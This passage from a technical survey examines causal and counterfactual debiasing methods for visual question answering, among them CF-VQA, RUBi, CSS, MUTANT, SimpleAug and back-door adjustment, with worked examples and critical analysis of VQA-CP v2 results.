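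Now suppose the photograph is too dark to show the color, and the combined branch gives both answers 0.5. The difference for "yellow" is still 0.019. For "green" it is log σ(0.5) − log σ(0) = 0.219, so the method again answers "green". The image gives no reason to prefer either color, so a person would guess yellow, but the method returns the color that the wording makes less likely.

### Why the rarer answer wins a tie

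This happens because the curve log σ(*x*) flattens as *x* increases. Its slope is 1 − σ(*x*), which is 0.50 at *x* = 0 and 0.05 at *x* = 3. The subtraction measures how far the curve rises between *z*<sub>q</sub> + *c* and *z*<sub>q</sub> + *z*<sub>k</sub>. For a frequent answer, both points lie on the flat part of the curve, so the same combined score produces a smaller rise.

When two answers have the same combined score, the rarer one therefore wins if that score is above *c*. Below *c*, the differences are negative and the more common answer wins. For example, if both answers have a combined score of −0.5, "yellow" gets −0.030 and beats "green", which gets −0.281. With the image-only branch included, the rarer answer wins when *z*<sub>v</sub> + *z*<sub>k</sub> exceeds 2*c*.

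The curve can also produce a wrong answer when the visual evidence is clear. The difference for "yellow" can never exceed −log σ(3) = 0.049, however high its combined score, and "green" passes that value once its combined score is above 0.10. Suppose the banana is plainly yellow, and the combined branch gives "yellow" 5 and "green" 0.5. The subtraction still returns "green", because its difference is 0.219 and that of "yellow" is 0.048. The subtraction gets this banana right only if the combined branch pushes the score of "green" down to about *c*, which a well-trained branch often will.

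If CF-VQA used the plain sum *z*<sub>q</sub> + *z*<sub>v</sub> + *z*<sub>k</sub> with no curve, the question score would cancel in the subtraction, leaving *z*<sub>v</sub> + *z*<sub>k</sub> − 2*c*. This would rank answers as the model does without its question-only branch. Any difference between CF-VQA and dropping that branch, including the preference for rare answers, therefore comes from the curve.

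The preference is much weaker with HM, which gives "green" 0.171 and "yellow" 0.143 in the tied example, a lead of 0.03 instead of 0.20. Under HM, a low question score can add at most log 2, or 0.69, to an answer's lead in a tie. Under SUM, the lead can grow to the full distance between the combined score and *c*, so it can be large when *c* is very negative.

### How training chooses *c*

The constant controls how sharply the image-free scores separate the answers. With SUM, the image-free share of each answer is σ(*z*<sub>q</sub> + *c*) divided by the total over all answers. In the banana example, *c* = 0 gives "yellow" 66% and "green" 34%. With *c* = 5 the shares are almost equal, and with *c* = −5 they are 95% and 5%. Niu and colleagues wanted the image-free scores to be about as sharp as the full scores, so they fit *c* by minimizing

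−(1/|𝒜|) Σ<sub>a</sub> *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*, *k*) · log *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*\*, *k*\*)

Here 𝒜 is the set of candidate answers and each *p* is the softmax of the corresponding fused scores.

*Supplementary Materials for “Counterfactual VQA”* (2021) states that the bias remains if *c* is extremely large or extremely small. Under SUM, this is right for a large *c*, because the subtracted term goes to zero for every answer and the ordinary score determines the prediction. It is wrong for a very negative *c*, because the subtracted term, log σ(*z*<sub>q</sub> + 2*c*), approaches *z*<sub>q</sub> + 2*c*, which still differs between answers. The supplement treats this term as the same constant for all answers, but the subtraction is actually strongest in this case. In the tied example with *c* = −5, "green" leads by 2.4 points instead of 0.2.

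The fitting rule probably pushes *c* toward very negative values. The full model and the question-only branch learn from the same training answers. Averaged over all the images paired with a question, the full model's shares should come close to the training shares, which the question-only branch also learns. The image-free shares match that average best when *c* is very negative, because a higher *c* flattens the image-free shares. If so, when the training data has a strong prior, the subtraction works much like dividing by the training frequencies, which is how the blind inverted program gets its answers.

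### RUBi and Learned-Mixin as indirect effects

Niu and colleagues also interpret the two older methods in causal terms. There is a second way to split the total effect, which removes the question from the direct path in both terms. The result is the natural indirect effect:

NIE = *Z*<sub>q\*,k</sub> − *Z*<sub>q\*,k\*</sub>

RUBi multiplies the combined score by a mask, so its fused score is *z*<sub>k</sub> · σ(*z*<sub>q</sub>). When the question is missing, the mask is σ(*c*) for every answer, and the natural indirect effect is (*z*<sub>k</sub> − *c*) · σ(*c*). This ranks the answers in the same order as *z*<sub>k</sub>, the score RUBi uses at test time. Discarding the question-only branch at test time therefore gives the same answers as using the natural indirect effect, and the same argument covers Learned-Mixin.

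The total indirect effect keeps the question in both terms. For RUBi it is

TIE = (*z*<sub>k</sub> − *c*) · σ(*z*<sub>q</sub>)

which takes a few changed lines of code and one extra parameter. On VQA-CP v2, with S-MRL, the base model that Cadene and colleagues used for RUBi, the change raised accuracy from 47.11% to 54.69%. Yes/no accuracy rose from 68.65% to 89.90% and number accuracy from 20.28% to 32.39%, while accuracy on the other questions fell from 43.18% to 42.01%.

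Niu and colleagues argue that the total indirect effect preserves useful language context, and their examples give this some support. For "Is this area large or small?", RUBi gives its highest probabilities to "old" (36%) and "yes" (33%), while the version with subtraction gives "small" 95%. For "What brand of truck is shown?", RUBi's top answers are "no" and "yes", and the version with subtraction answers "ford". In another example, subtraction does worse. RUBi identifies some round green things as "peas" with 97% probability, but after subtraction "vegetables" leads with 27% and "peas" drops to 20%. These are selected examples, and the fall in accuracy on the other questions suggests that gains and losses roughly cancel.

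In the preprint, Niu and colleagues also derive the total indirect effect for Learned-Mixin:

TIE = log σ(*z*<sub>k</sub>) + (*g*(*k*) − *c*<sub>g</sub>) · log σ(*z*<sub>q</sub>)

When the constant *c*<sub>g</sub> is larger than the weight *g*(*k*), a higher question score lowers an answer's total score, so rare answers receive a bonus. With the best *c*<sub>g</sub>, accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test rose by more than 8 points. The fitting rule did not find that value, so it could be found only by checking test accuracy. The published supplement omits this result.

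### What the subtraction adds on VQA-CP v2

Niu and colleagues trained each fused model and then scored it twice, once with the combined branch alone, as RUBi does, and once with the subtraction. The rows without a fusion function are baselines they retrained themselves.

| Model and score used | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 37.69 | 43.17 | 12.53 | 41.72 |
| UpDn, HM, combined branch alone | 47.97 | 69.19 | 18.80 | 44.86 |
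| UpDn, HM, subtraction | 49.74 | 74.81 | 18.46 | 45.19 |
| UpDn, SUM, combined branch alone | 47.29 | 72.26 | 12.54 | 43.74 |
| UpDn, SUM, subtraction | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 |
| S-MRL | 37.09 | 41.39 | 12.46 | 41.60 |
| S-MRL, SUM, combined branch alone | 48.27 | 74.60 | 20.96 | 41.96 |
| S-MRL, SUM, subtraction | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 |

With SUM on UpDn, the subtraction adds 6.3 points to overall accuracy, about 5.5 of them from yes/no questions. Accuracy on the other questions rises by 1.2 points. CF-VQA's 44.97% on those questions is 3.3 points above the retrained UpDn but 1.1 points below the 46.05% for UpDn that the paper's main table copies from earlier work.

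The yes/no accuracy is suspiciously high. Niu and colleagues' model scored 91.15% on yes/no questions in the shifted test after training on the skewed VQA-CP data, but 82.51% when trained and tested on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are balanced. Worse training data should not raise the accuracy of a model that takes its answers from the image. The higher score would make sense if the model leaned toward answers that were rare in training.

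Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, evaluated the trained S-MRL model in a third way, using its ordinary fused score. It reached 37.10%, the same as a plain S-MRL. So the same weights reach 37%, 48% or 55% depending on which score the tester uses, although the network extracts the same information from the image each time. The code released by Niu, Tang and colleagues (2021) saves separate results for each score, so a tester can compare them from one training run.

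The gain also depends on using the same *c* for every answer. Niu and colleagues tried two alternatives on S-MRL. One based each answer's constant on how often the answer appears in the training data, and the other learned each constant without constraints.

| Constants for the missing inputs | SUM | HM |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every answer | 55.05 | 51.27 |
| Following training frequencies | 38.06 | 46.29 |
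| Learned freely for each answer | 27.52 | 31.27 |

For comparison, plain S-MRL scores 38.46% in the original RUBi paper. Niu and colleagues suggest that a uniform constant gives a "safe estimation" of the direct effect. It may, but no fact about the network determines which constant correctly represents a missing input. They prefer the uniform constant because of an analogy with human guessing and because of the test score, and the choice of constant changes the SUM result by 27 points.

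### Scores on held-out training questions

Niu and colleagues followed the 2020 advice to set aside 8,000 questions from the VQA-CP training set. The table compares two versions of CF-VQA with RandImg, the random-image regularizer that exploits the reversed priors.

| Model | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Held-out, all | Held-out, yes/no | VQA v2, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, HM | 49.74 | 74.81 | 65.47 | 79.09 | 63.73 |
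| S-MRL, SUM | 55.05 | 90.61 | 57.86 | 66.24 | 60.94 |
| UpDn with RandImg, λ = 12 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 54.24 | 64.22 | 57.24 |

S-MRL with SUM, the version with the best test score, has results much like RandImg's. It answers 91% of yes/no questions correctly when the priors are reversed and 66% of the held-out ones, which have the training priors. That is worse than the 70% a program gets on the held-out yes/no questions by ignoring the image and guessing in proportion to the training answers. The supplement's conclusion from the held-out scores, that CF-VQA "performs robustly", doesn't hold for SUM on yes/no questions.

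The evidence for HM on UpDn is stronger. Its held-out score is close to the 64.73% that a plain UpDn reached in the 2020 experiments, though probably on a different sample of 8,000 questions. Its yes/no accuracy is similar on both sets, at 79% and 75%. Its test accuracy is 12 points above the retrained baseline overall and 3.5 points above it on the other questions, with little or no visible loss in held-out accuracy. This fits HM's formula, which implies a weaker preference for rare answers. Number questions remain unsolved, with accuracy falling from 46% on the held-out set to 18% on the test.

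### Learning from both sets of scores

Niu and Zhang acknowledge that debiasing methods of this kind are "only applicable in domains where the test distribution is known in advance". To address this, they propose Introspective Distillation, which trains a new model on a mixture of the annotators' answers and the predictions left after subtracting the question's direct effect.

1. Train CF-VQA and freeze it. For each training example it supplies an ordinary prediction and a subtracted one.
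2. Measure the cross-entropy error of each prediction against the annotators' answers.
3. Build a target from the annotators' answers and the subtracted prediction. The weight on the annotators' answers is the ordinary prediction's share of the two errors. With errors of 0.1 (ordinary) and 0.9 (subtracted), the annotators' answers get a weight of 0.1 and the subtracted prediction 0.9.
4. Train a plain model without extra branches to reproduce the target.

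When the ordinary prediction easily gets an example right, the prior may have been enough to answer it, so the new model learns mostly from the subtracted prediction for that example. The weight on the annotators' answers was below 0.05 for 9.6% of examples in the VQA-CP v2 training set, compared with 0.4% on VQA v2.

With CF-VQA on S-MRL as the teacher, the new model scored 55.17% on the test. After retraining on VQA v2 it scored 63.40%, slightly above plain S-MRL's 63.12%. On held-out VQA-CP questions it scored 59.96%, 2.1 points more than its teacher, with almost all of the gain coming from "number" and "other" questions. Its yes/no accuracy was 66.81% on held-out questions and 90.79% on the test, so it inherited its teacher's lean toward the rarer answer, which its score on the balanced VQA v2 does not show.

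Niu and Zhang also tested Learned-Mixin with its entropy penalty on the held-out questions. It scored 58.38%, about six points below plain UpDn's 64.73%, similar to its seven-point loss on VQA v2.

### A graph with annotators in it

Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, object that CF-VQA removes only the question's direct effect and not the image's direct effect, so the model can answer by naming a prominent object. When asked "Is she eating?" about a photograph of a woman and a cat, CF-VQA answered "cat" with high confidence.

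PW-VQA ("possible worlds VQA") starts from a different causal graph. It separates the true answer from the model's predicted answer and draws arrows from the true answer to the question and the image. It also adds an unobserved common cause of the question and answer, the annotator's experience, which shapes what people ask and how they reply. The question and the image both cause the predicted answer, so a strong link from one can "explain away" the other. For example, the image seems to add nothing if the question's wording already accounts for the answer.

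The network keeps CF-VQA's branches, training errors and constant *c*, and changes the fusion function. After factoring, the new function is

*h* = (1/(α + 1)) · log[ (*s*<sub>q</sub> *s*<sub>v</sub> *s*<sub>k</sub>)<sup>α</sup> · (*s*<sub>v</sub> *s*<sub>k</sub> + *s*<sub>q</sub> *s*<sub>k</sub> + *s*<sub>q</sub> *s*<sub>v</sub>) ]

where *s*<sub>q</sub>, *s*<sub>v</sub> and *s*<sub>k</sub> are the sigmoids of the three branch scores and α is a setting. The paper gives two different formulas for the subtraction. One replaces only the combined score with *c*, which would remove the direct effects of both question and image. The other also replaces the image-only score, as CF-VQA does, which would leave the image's direct effect in the answer and so fail to fix the fault that Vosoughi and colleagues criticize.

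| Model on the VQA-CP v2 test | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, CF-VQA with SUM | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 |
| UpDn, PW-VQA | 59.06 | 88.26 | 52.89 | 45.45 |
| S-MRL, CF-VQA with SUM | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 |
| S-MRL, PW-VQA | 60.26 | 88.09 | 59.13 | 45.99 |

Nearly all of PW-VQA's improvement over CF-VQA is in number questions; on the other questions, the gain is about half a point or less. Vosoughi and colleagues present this as progress on a problem that Niu and colleagues had left open. But S-MRL with PW-VQA scores 59% on number questions when the priors change and only 43% when trained and tested on VQA v2, the same warning sign as with yes/no questions. The blind inverted program scores 49% on the shifted number questions. Without a held-out score, these results cannot show that the model counts better.

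The choice of α is based on VQA-CP test scores, and it strongly affects the results for SAN. SAN with PW-VQA scored 57.06% with α = 1.4 and 42.75% with α = 1.5, the value the paper reports as best. With UpDn and S-MRL, the score varied by only one to two points for α between 1 and 2.

Adding the annotators to the graph is a step toward describing how the data arose, but the details do not fit VQA well. Different workers wrote the questions and the answers, so one annotator's experience cannot be the common cause of both, though the image or the annotators' shared habits could be. The subtraction also does not remove the common cause. It uses scores from a network that has already learned from the confounded data, and nothing in training measures or adjusts for the annotators' experience.

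### What the causal graph describes

CF-VQA's graph accurately describes its network. The question reaches the fused score through its own branch and through the main model, and a tester can cut either path by replacing that path's score with *c*. After choosing *c*, the tester can compute the direct effect within the network exactly.

The causal graph describes the network much better than it describes how the questions and answers came about. Niu and colleagues note that setting an input is the same as observing it if the input has no confounder. This condition holds for a network, since a tester can feed it any question with any image, but it fails for the dataset, where the image prompts the question and the graph has no arrow for that influence.

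The missing arrow matters because the question-only branch learns from the dataset. For "Is there a clock" questions, the branch learns to predict "yes", and the graph treats this as a direct effect of the wording rather than a result of the clocks in the pictures. The branch learns how often each answer followed the wording in training, whatever the reason, so its output also contains the good language context that Niu and colleagues want to keep.

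Subtracting those frequencies can help or hurt, depending on where the model will be used. If the questions come from people who can see the picture, the association persists and the subtraction lowers accuracy, as on the held-out questions. If the association reverses, the subtraction raises accuracy, as on the VQA-CP test. If the questions are unrelated to the pictures, the right correction is to ignore the training frequencies, and a method that favors rare answers overcorrects. A graph of the network's branches does not show which of these situations applies.

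The experiments provide little evidence for choosing one graph over another. Niu and colleagues repeated them with a simpler graph that has no direct arrow from image to answer. With SUM on UpDn, the overall score was 53.55% under both graphs. With SUM on S-MRL, it was 54.52% under the simpler graph and 55.05% under the original. With HM on S-MRL, the simpler graph did better, scoring 52.68% against 51.27%. According to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), estimates of direct and indirect effects require strong assumptions about the graph and the absence of hidden confounding, and they become fragile when researchers cannot list all the mediators. In VQA data the confounding is observable, since the dataset includes the image that prompted each question.

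## Training on edited images and questions

CF-VQA leaves the skewed training data as it is and corrects the scores afterwards. Other methods edit one thing in a training example, such as an object in the photograph or a word in the question, so that the right answer changes or disappears. They then train the model on both the original and the edited copy, which is called a counterfactual sample. The edit is literally an intervention, because erasing a tie from a photograph removes the tie but leaves the things that usually appear with ties unchanged.

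### Objects that should and should not matter

In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) used edited images first to test models and then to train them. (Agarwal is not the Agrawal who led the work on VQA-CP.) They took VQA v2 questions for which all ten annotators agreed on the answer, and used a generative network to erase an object from the image and fill in a plausible background.

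An invariant edit removes an object that neither the question nor the answer mentions, so the answer should stay the same. For example, if the question asks for the color of a surfboard, the surfer can be removed. A covariant edit removes one of the objects that a question asks the model to count, so the answer should drop by one. To keep the pictures believable, Agarwal and colleagues removed only objects that cover less than 10% of the image and barely overlap those relevant to the question.

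They tested a simple network without attention, an attention model (SAAA) and a model built from neural modules (SNMN). All figures are percentages.

| | Simple network | SAAA | SNMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 60.2 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| Invariant edits: answer changed | 17.9 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| of these, from right to wrong | 7.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| of these, from wrong to right | 6.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
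| Accuracy on the original counting questions | 39.4 | 49.9 | 47.9 |
| Covariant edits: answer did not drop by one | 81.4 | 78.4 | 78.9 |

Bad edits explain few of the changed answers. Three people checked 4,960 edited pictures on which at least one model had changed its answer, and for 91% of them all three agreed that the original answer was still correct.

Agarwal and colleagues emphasize cases where removing an object from the image changed a model's answer from wrong to right. They calculate that, with 3,000 possible answers, a random change would correct a wrong answer about 0.013% of the time, and conclude from the observed rate of 6.9% that the model must have been relying on the removed object. This overstates the evidence, because almost any change to a wrong answer on a yes/no question makes it right. Some of their examples are still convincing. The models failed to recognize a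 kitchen when the picture contained a bowl, apparently because they associated bowls with bathrooms, but recognized it once the bowl was removed.

A blind model never changes its answer when the image is edited, so it would pass the invariant test perfectly and fail every covariant edit. The invariant test therefore detects models that rely on irrelevant objects, and only the covariant test can detect a language prior.

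The counting figures include questions that the models got wrong even before the edit. Answers changed from right to wrong on 29% to 32% of the covariant edits. Given the models' accuracy on the original questions, a model that had counted correctly failed after the edit roughly 63% to 73% of the time.

Training on the edits helped with counting but hardly at all elsewhere. When Agarwal and colleagues continued training on invariant edits for all question types, the share of changed answers fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points. When they used both kinds of edit but only counting questions, the failure rate on covariant edits fell from 77–84% to 52–60%, while accuracy on the original counting questions changed by less than half a point.

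### Masking what matters: CSS

*Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) introduces CSS, a method that deletes object features or words during training instead of generating pictures. Given a photograph of a man with a green tie and the question "What color is the man's tie?", CSS could delete the tie's features or the word "tie".

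1. Train on the original example as usual.
2. Choose at random whether to edit the image or the question. Suppose it is the image.
3. Keep only the detected objects whose names are closest in meaning to the nouns in the question and answer. Here these might be the tie, the shirt and the man.
4. Score each one by how strongly the probability of "green" responds to a small change in the object's features.
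5. Exponentiate the scores and take objects from the top until they hold more than 65% of the total. With invented scores of 2 for the tie, 1 for the shirt and 0.1 for the man, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. The tie alone holds 66%, so it is the only critical object.
6. Delete the critical objects. The edited image has the shirt and the man but no tie.
7. Assign an answer. The model first answers the question from the tie alone. If "green" is among its top answers, the tie must have been the evidence, so "green" is no longer correct for the edited image and the target for every answer becomes zero.
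8. Train on the edited example.

To edit the question, CSS leaves the question type in place and blanks out the remaining word that most affects the answer, which is "tie" in this example. The rest of the procedure is the same.

In step 7, if the model does not answer "green" when shown only the tie, "green" stays the right answer for the picture without the tie. This is a sensible precaution when step 5 has picked the wrong object. But early in training, when the model rarely gets the tie's color right, it trains the model to guess.

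The gain from CSS depends largely on the model it is added to. On VQA-CP v2, it raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.74% to 41.16% and that of Learned-Mixin with the entropy penalty from 52.45% to 58.95%. The small gain for UpDn is what one would expect from a network that ignores the image. If half of such a network's examples for a given question wording have the usual answers and the other half have zeros, its best score for each answer is halved, but the ranking of the answers does not change.

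In Learned-Mixin, the bias-only model still favors the common answer even when the evidence has been deleted. The main model therefore has to score that answer well below the rare ones to lower the combined prediction for it. That is probably why the combination reaches 84.37% on yes/no questions when the priors reverse, but only 73.25% after retraining on the balanced VQA v2.

Chen and colleagues also report that the objects that most influence the answer became more relevant, scoring 33.4 against 29.7 for Learned-Mixin alone. They measure relevance with the same word similarity that selects objects in step 3, so the measurement is not independent of the training. The extended version, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), reports lower relevance scores throughout, and in it the original CSS scores below plain Learned-Mixin (16.5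 against 17.8).

### New answers instead of no answer: MUTANT

CSS mostly trains the model on what the answer is not. *MUTANT* (2020) describes edits whose new answer a program can work out. If the program erases one of three people in a picture, the answer to "How many people are there?" becomes "two". Erasing every object that a yes/no question asks about turns "yes" into "no". Inverting an object's colors gives it a new color, which may be unrealistic.

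The procedure also edits questions. "Is the lady holding the baby?" becomes "Is the lady not holding the baby?" or "Is the cat holding the baby?", and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". If the procedure blanks out a key word, the new answer is only a category, such as "color". In total it made about 680,000 edited examples, 1.5 for each original. Negated questions are the largest group, with about 238,000 examples.

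MUTANT also adds three training terms:

- Answer projection places image-question pairs and answers in one space and pulls each pair toward its right answer, so that similar answers lie close together.
- Type exposure predicts the question type and rules out answers that do not fit it, regardless of how common the remaining ones are.
- Pairwise consistency compares an original with its edited copy. The similarity between the two predicted answers should match the similarity between the two right answers.

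Type exposure relies on the question type, the feature that determines the VQA-CP split, although it doesn't use the test answers.

### Supervising the gradient

Mixing edited examples into the training data discards the information about which original each one came from. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, use the pairing itself. For the roughly 7% of VQA-CP training questions that have human attention maps, they delete the image regions people looked at and set every answer to zero. They then add a loss on the model's gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the answer's score fastest:

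*L*<sub>GS</sub> = 1 − (*g* · *ĝ*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*ĝ*‖)

Here *g* is the model's gradient at one member of the pair, and *ĝ* is the vector from that member to the other. The loss is zero when *g* and *ĝ* point in the same direction.

Suppose two numbers describe an image, one for the banana and one for the background. The original is (1, 1) and the edited copy, without the banana, is (0, 1). The step from the edited copy to the original is (1, 0), so the score for "yellow" should increase only with the first number. A model with gradient (0.6, 0.8) relies mostly on the background and has a loss of 0.4, while a gradient of (1, 0) gives a loss of zero.

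### Borrowing questions from other photographs

*Discovering the Unknown Knowns* (2021) introduces SimpleAug, which pairs a question written for one training image with other training images and derives the answers from object annotations or an object detector. It does not edit the images or questions.

For the question "Is there a cat on the pillow?", SimpleAug assigns "yes" to a photograph with both a cat and a pillow, and "no" to one with only a pillow. It answers "how many" questions with the number of annotated objects and takes colors from the detector. These rules use only nouns, so the "yes" is wrong if the cat is under the pillow. To limit such errors, SimpleAug drops any question whose original answer the rules fail to reproduce.

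A separate rule, paraphrasing, finds training questions with almost the same wording and swaps them between their photographs. It adds an example only when the question-answer pair occurs fewer than five times.

SimpleAug adds about 5.5 million examples to the original 438,000. An UpDn model trained on the original data got 3.1 million of the added examples wrong, although that data included the photographs.

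### Which questions improved

The columns from "All" to "Other" give accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test, and the last column gives the score of a second copy of each model trained on VQA v2. The Learned-Mixin rows include the entropy penalty. Chen and colleagues' copy of that model scored much higher on VQA v2 than the 56.35% reported in other papers.

| Model | All | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, retrained |
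|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| UpDn, CSS | 41.16 | 43.96 | 12.78 | 47.48 | 63.47 |
| Learned-Mixin | 52.45 | 69.81 | 44.46 | 45.54 | 61.64 |
| Learned-Mixin, CSS | 58.95 | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 | 59.91 |
| UpDn, MUTANT | 61.72 | 88.90 | 49.68 | 50.78 | 62.56 |
| UpDn, SimpleAug | 52.65 | 66.40 | 43.43 | 47.98 | 64.34 |
| Unshuffling, gradient supervision | 46.8 | 64.5 | 15.3 | 45.9 | – |

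Since "other" questions make up about 56% of the test, they account for roughly 1.5 of the 6.5 points CSS adds to Learned-Mixin, 2.6 of MUTANT's 22 points and 1.1 of SimpleAug's 13. These gains are small, but most earlier methods had none on these questions. SimpleAug also improves every category on VQA v2, where the training and validation photographs are different, so that improvement cannot come from training on the test photographs.

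Most VQA-CP test photographs also appear in training, so a program that generates millions of new questions about the training photographs will sometimes produce a question close to one in the test set, about the same picture. This might help models on the test, but none of these papers measures how much.

### Does changing the data defeat the test?

Niu and colleagues leave methods of this kind out of their main comparison. They object that adding samples changes the training prior, which "violates the original intention of VQA-CP". The benchmark tests whether a model trained on skewed data can avoid relying on the skew. If the added samples even out the answers, the model's score no longer shows whether it can. Niu and colleagues study unbiased inference after biased training, and they describe counterfactual training data as complementary to this.

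The objection is correct that a score of 61.72% after training on 680,000 extra examples is not evidence that UpDn resists priors, and that ranking it against CF-VQA mixes two kinds of result. But someone who needs a working VQA model has no reason to keep the data skewed. Goyal and colleagues also changed the data when they built VQA v2, and researchers generally don't regard that as cheating.

Changing the training can also have much the same effect as changing the data. Giving an example nine times the weight in the loss has the same effect, on average, as putting nine copies of it into the dataset. Training with a product of experts does something similar when the model learns nine times as much from a rare "yes" as from a common "no".

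*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* gives a better criterion, that a single trained model must do well on both the shifted test and ordinary data. Changing the training data is a legitimate remedy if the resulting model meets this criterion. RandImg fails it because it loses ten points on held-out questions.

Few of the methods in the table have been tested both ways with the same model. Gradient supervision has, and its model scored 46.8% on the VQA-CP test and 62.4% on 8,000 held-out training questions. The scores of 59.91% for CSS and 64.34% for SimpleAug come from retrained copies, so they do not show how the models that scored 58.95% and 52.65% on VQA-CP, respectively, would do on ordinary data. The 62.56% for UpDn with MUTANT also comes from a retrained copy.

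*MUTANT* does include one such check, on a larger model. LXMERT with MUTANT scored 69.52% on the VQA-CP test and, without retraining, 67.63% on the official VQA v2 test, including 88.56% on yes/no questions. Since "yes" and "no" are about equally common in the VQA v2 test, a model that only favored the rarer training answer would score far below that. The check is less demanding than a held-out set with the skewed priors, but it is good evidence that this model uses the image for yes/no questions.

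### The edits or the rebalancing?

Each of these methods shows the model what difference an object or a word makes, but also changes how often each answer follows each question wording. The ablations only partly separate these two effects. For yes/no questions, they mostly suggest that the improvement comes from the changed answer frequencies.

SimpleAug's paraphrasing rule edits no images and adds only examples with rare answers, so it amounts to copying rare examples with slightly different wording. Used alone on UpDn, it raised yes/no accuracy from 42.27% to 86.56%, close to MUTANT's level, and overall accuracy to 52.57%. Accuracy on "other" questions fell from 46.05% to 45.47%. The rules that generate new questions about photographs raised yes/no accuracy less, to 65.15%, but raised accuracy on "other" questions to 47.42%.

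*Discovering the Unknown Knowns* also trained UpDn on the generated examples alone. Compared with training on the original data, accuracy fell from 63.48% to 39.62% on VQA v2 and rose from 39.74% to 51.60% on VQA-CP. The generated data is noisy and evidently worse for learning to answer questions, but its answers are distributed differently from those in the original data, and on VQA-CP that outweighed the noise.

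The 2021 extension of CSS adds a contrastive loss, which pushes the model's prediction for an example toward its prediction for another example with the same question type and answer, and away from its predictions for a set of "negatives". The negatives can be edited samples or random ones, such as the same question with an unrelated image. The extension directly compares four models, all built on Learned-Mixin and an improved CSS.

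| Negatives in the contrastive loss | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrastive loss | 59.54 | 83.37 | 52.57 | 48.97 |
| Random | 60.74 | 89.49 | 52.05 | 48.06 |
| Edited | 61.13 | 90.09 | 53.48 | 48.06 |
| Both | 61.66 | 90.20 | 54.42 | 48.69 |

Random negatives produced three quarters of the gain that edited ones did. The 0.4-point difference between them comes from a single random seed, and neither kind helped with "other" questions. On plain UpDn, a variant of the loss that directly lowers the original answer's score on the negatives raised accuracy from 40.84% to 56.55%. Some of those negatives pair a question with a random image, so this variant works much like RandImg.

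MUTANT's edited data helps more than its extra training terms on questions that are hard to guess. Without those terms, the data raised UpDn's accuracy from 39.74% to 50.16% overall and by 4.1 points on "other" questions, the largest gain of any method here. The three terms then added 11.6 points overall but only 0.6 on "other" questions, and with LXMERT they lowered accuracy in that category from 59.29% to 57.78%. Answer projection alone raised UpDn's yes/no accuracy from 61.45% to 88.35% but cut its "other" accuracy from 50.14% to 32.89%, which is hard to describe as better use of the image.

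Adding Learned-Mixin to MUTANT lowered UpDn's accuracy from 61.72% to 55.38%. *MUTANT* attributes the drop to Learned-Mixin removing useful regularities along with harmful ones. A simpler possibility is that the edits had already weakened the prior, so Learned-Mixin overcorrected.

Tests of gradient supervision give the clearest evidence that edited examples themselves can help. The method gained 1.4 points on "other" questions, on both the test and the held-out set, and this gain came from the edited examples. Without the gradient loss, they added 1.7 points on the test and 1.2 on the held-out set. Adding the loss to a model already trained on the edited examples raised its score on the full test by 0.8 points, entirely through yes/no questions, and lowered its held-out score by 0.9 points. Teney and colleagues warn that yes/no scores vary a great deal between runs, and that a model that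 always gives the same answer can exceed 62% on such questions, compared with 64.5% for their model.

They tested whether correct pairing matters, by training with randomly paired examples. In image classification, this removed the benefit of the gradient loss, and in sentiment analysis, accuracy fell to about chance. They did not run this control on visual question answering.

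## Adjusting for common causes of question and answer

Another family of causal methods assumes that a confounder influences both the question and the answer. These methods try to average out its influence by calculation, usually with the back-door formula, without editing any examples.

### The clock question in numbers

Suppose a collection has 100,000 photographs, and 10% of them show a clock. Annotators write "Is there a clock?" for 9% of the photographs with a clock, because the clock caught their eye, and for 0.1% of those without one.

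| Photographs | Number | Share that get the question | Questions | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a clock | 10,000 | 9% | 900 | yes |
| Without a clock | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | no |

"Yes" is right for 900 of the 990 questions, or 91%. If someone asked the same question about every photograph, "yes" would be right 10% of the time.

The confounder *z* here is whether the photograph shows a clock. The ordinary probability of "yes" weights each value of *z* by how often it occurs with this question:

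*P*(yes | *Q*) = Σ<sub>z</sub> *P*(yes | *Q*, *z*) *P*(*z* | *Q*) = 1 × 0.91 + 0 × 0.09 = 0.91

The back-door formula weights it by how often it occurs overall:

*P*(yes | do(*Q*)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> *P*(yes | *Q*, *z*) *P*(*z*) = 1 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.90 = 0.10

The name "backdoor adjustment" comes from the causal graph, where the misleading link runs from the question backward along an arrow to the common cause *z*, then forward to the answer. The formula requires that *z* be recorded for every example, that it account for all of the confounding, and that the question occur at least sometimes with every value of *z*. If annotators never asked the question about photographs without a clock, the data would contain no answers to average for those photographs.

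Weighting the examples gives the same result. Each question about a clock photograph counts about 11 times (1/0.09), and each of the others counts 1,000 times (1/0.001). The weighted totals are 10,000 for "yes" and 90,000 for "no". This method requires an estimate of how likely annotators were to ask the question about each photograph. It also gives 90 examples 90% of the weight, so a few unusual ones can distort the result.

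### What changes when the model sees the photograph

The calculation above ignores the image, as a blind model does, but a VQA model receives it along with the question. If the image clearly shows a clock, or clearly shows none, the answer is the same whether an annotator chose the question or someone asked it at random. So when the image determines the answer, the ordinary probability *P*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) already equals the adjusted one.

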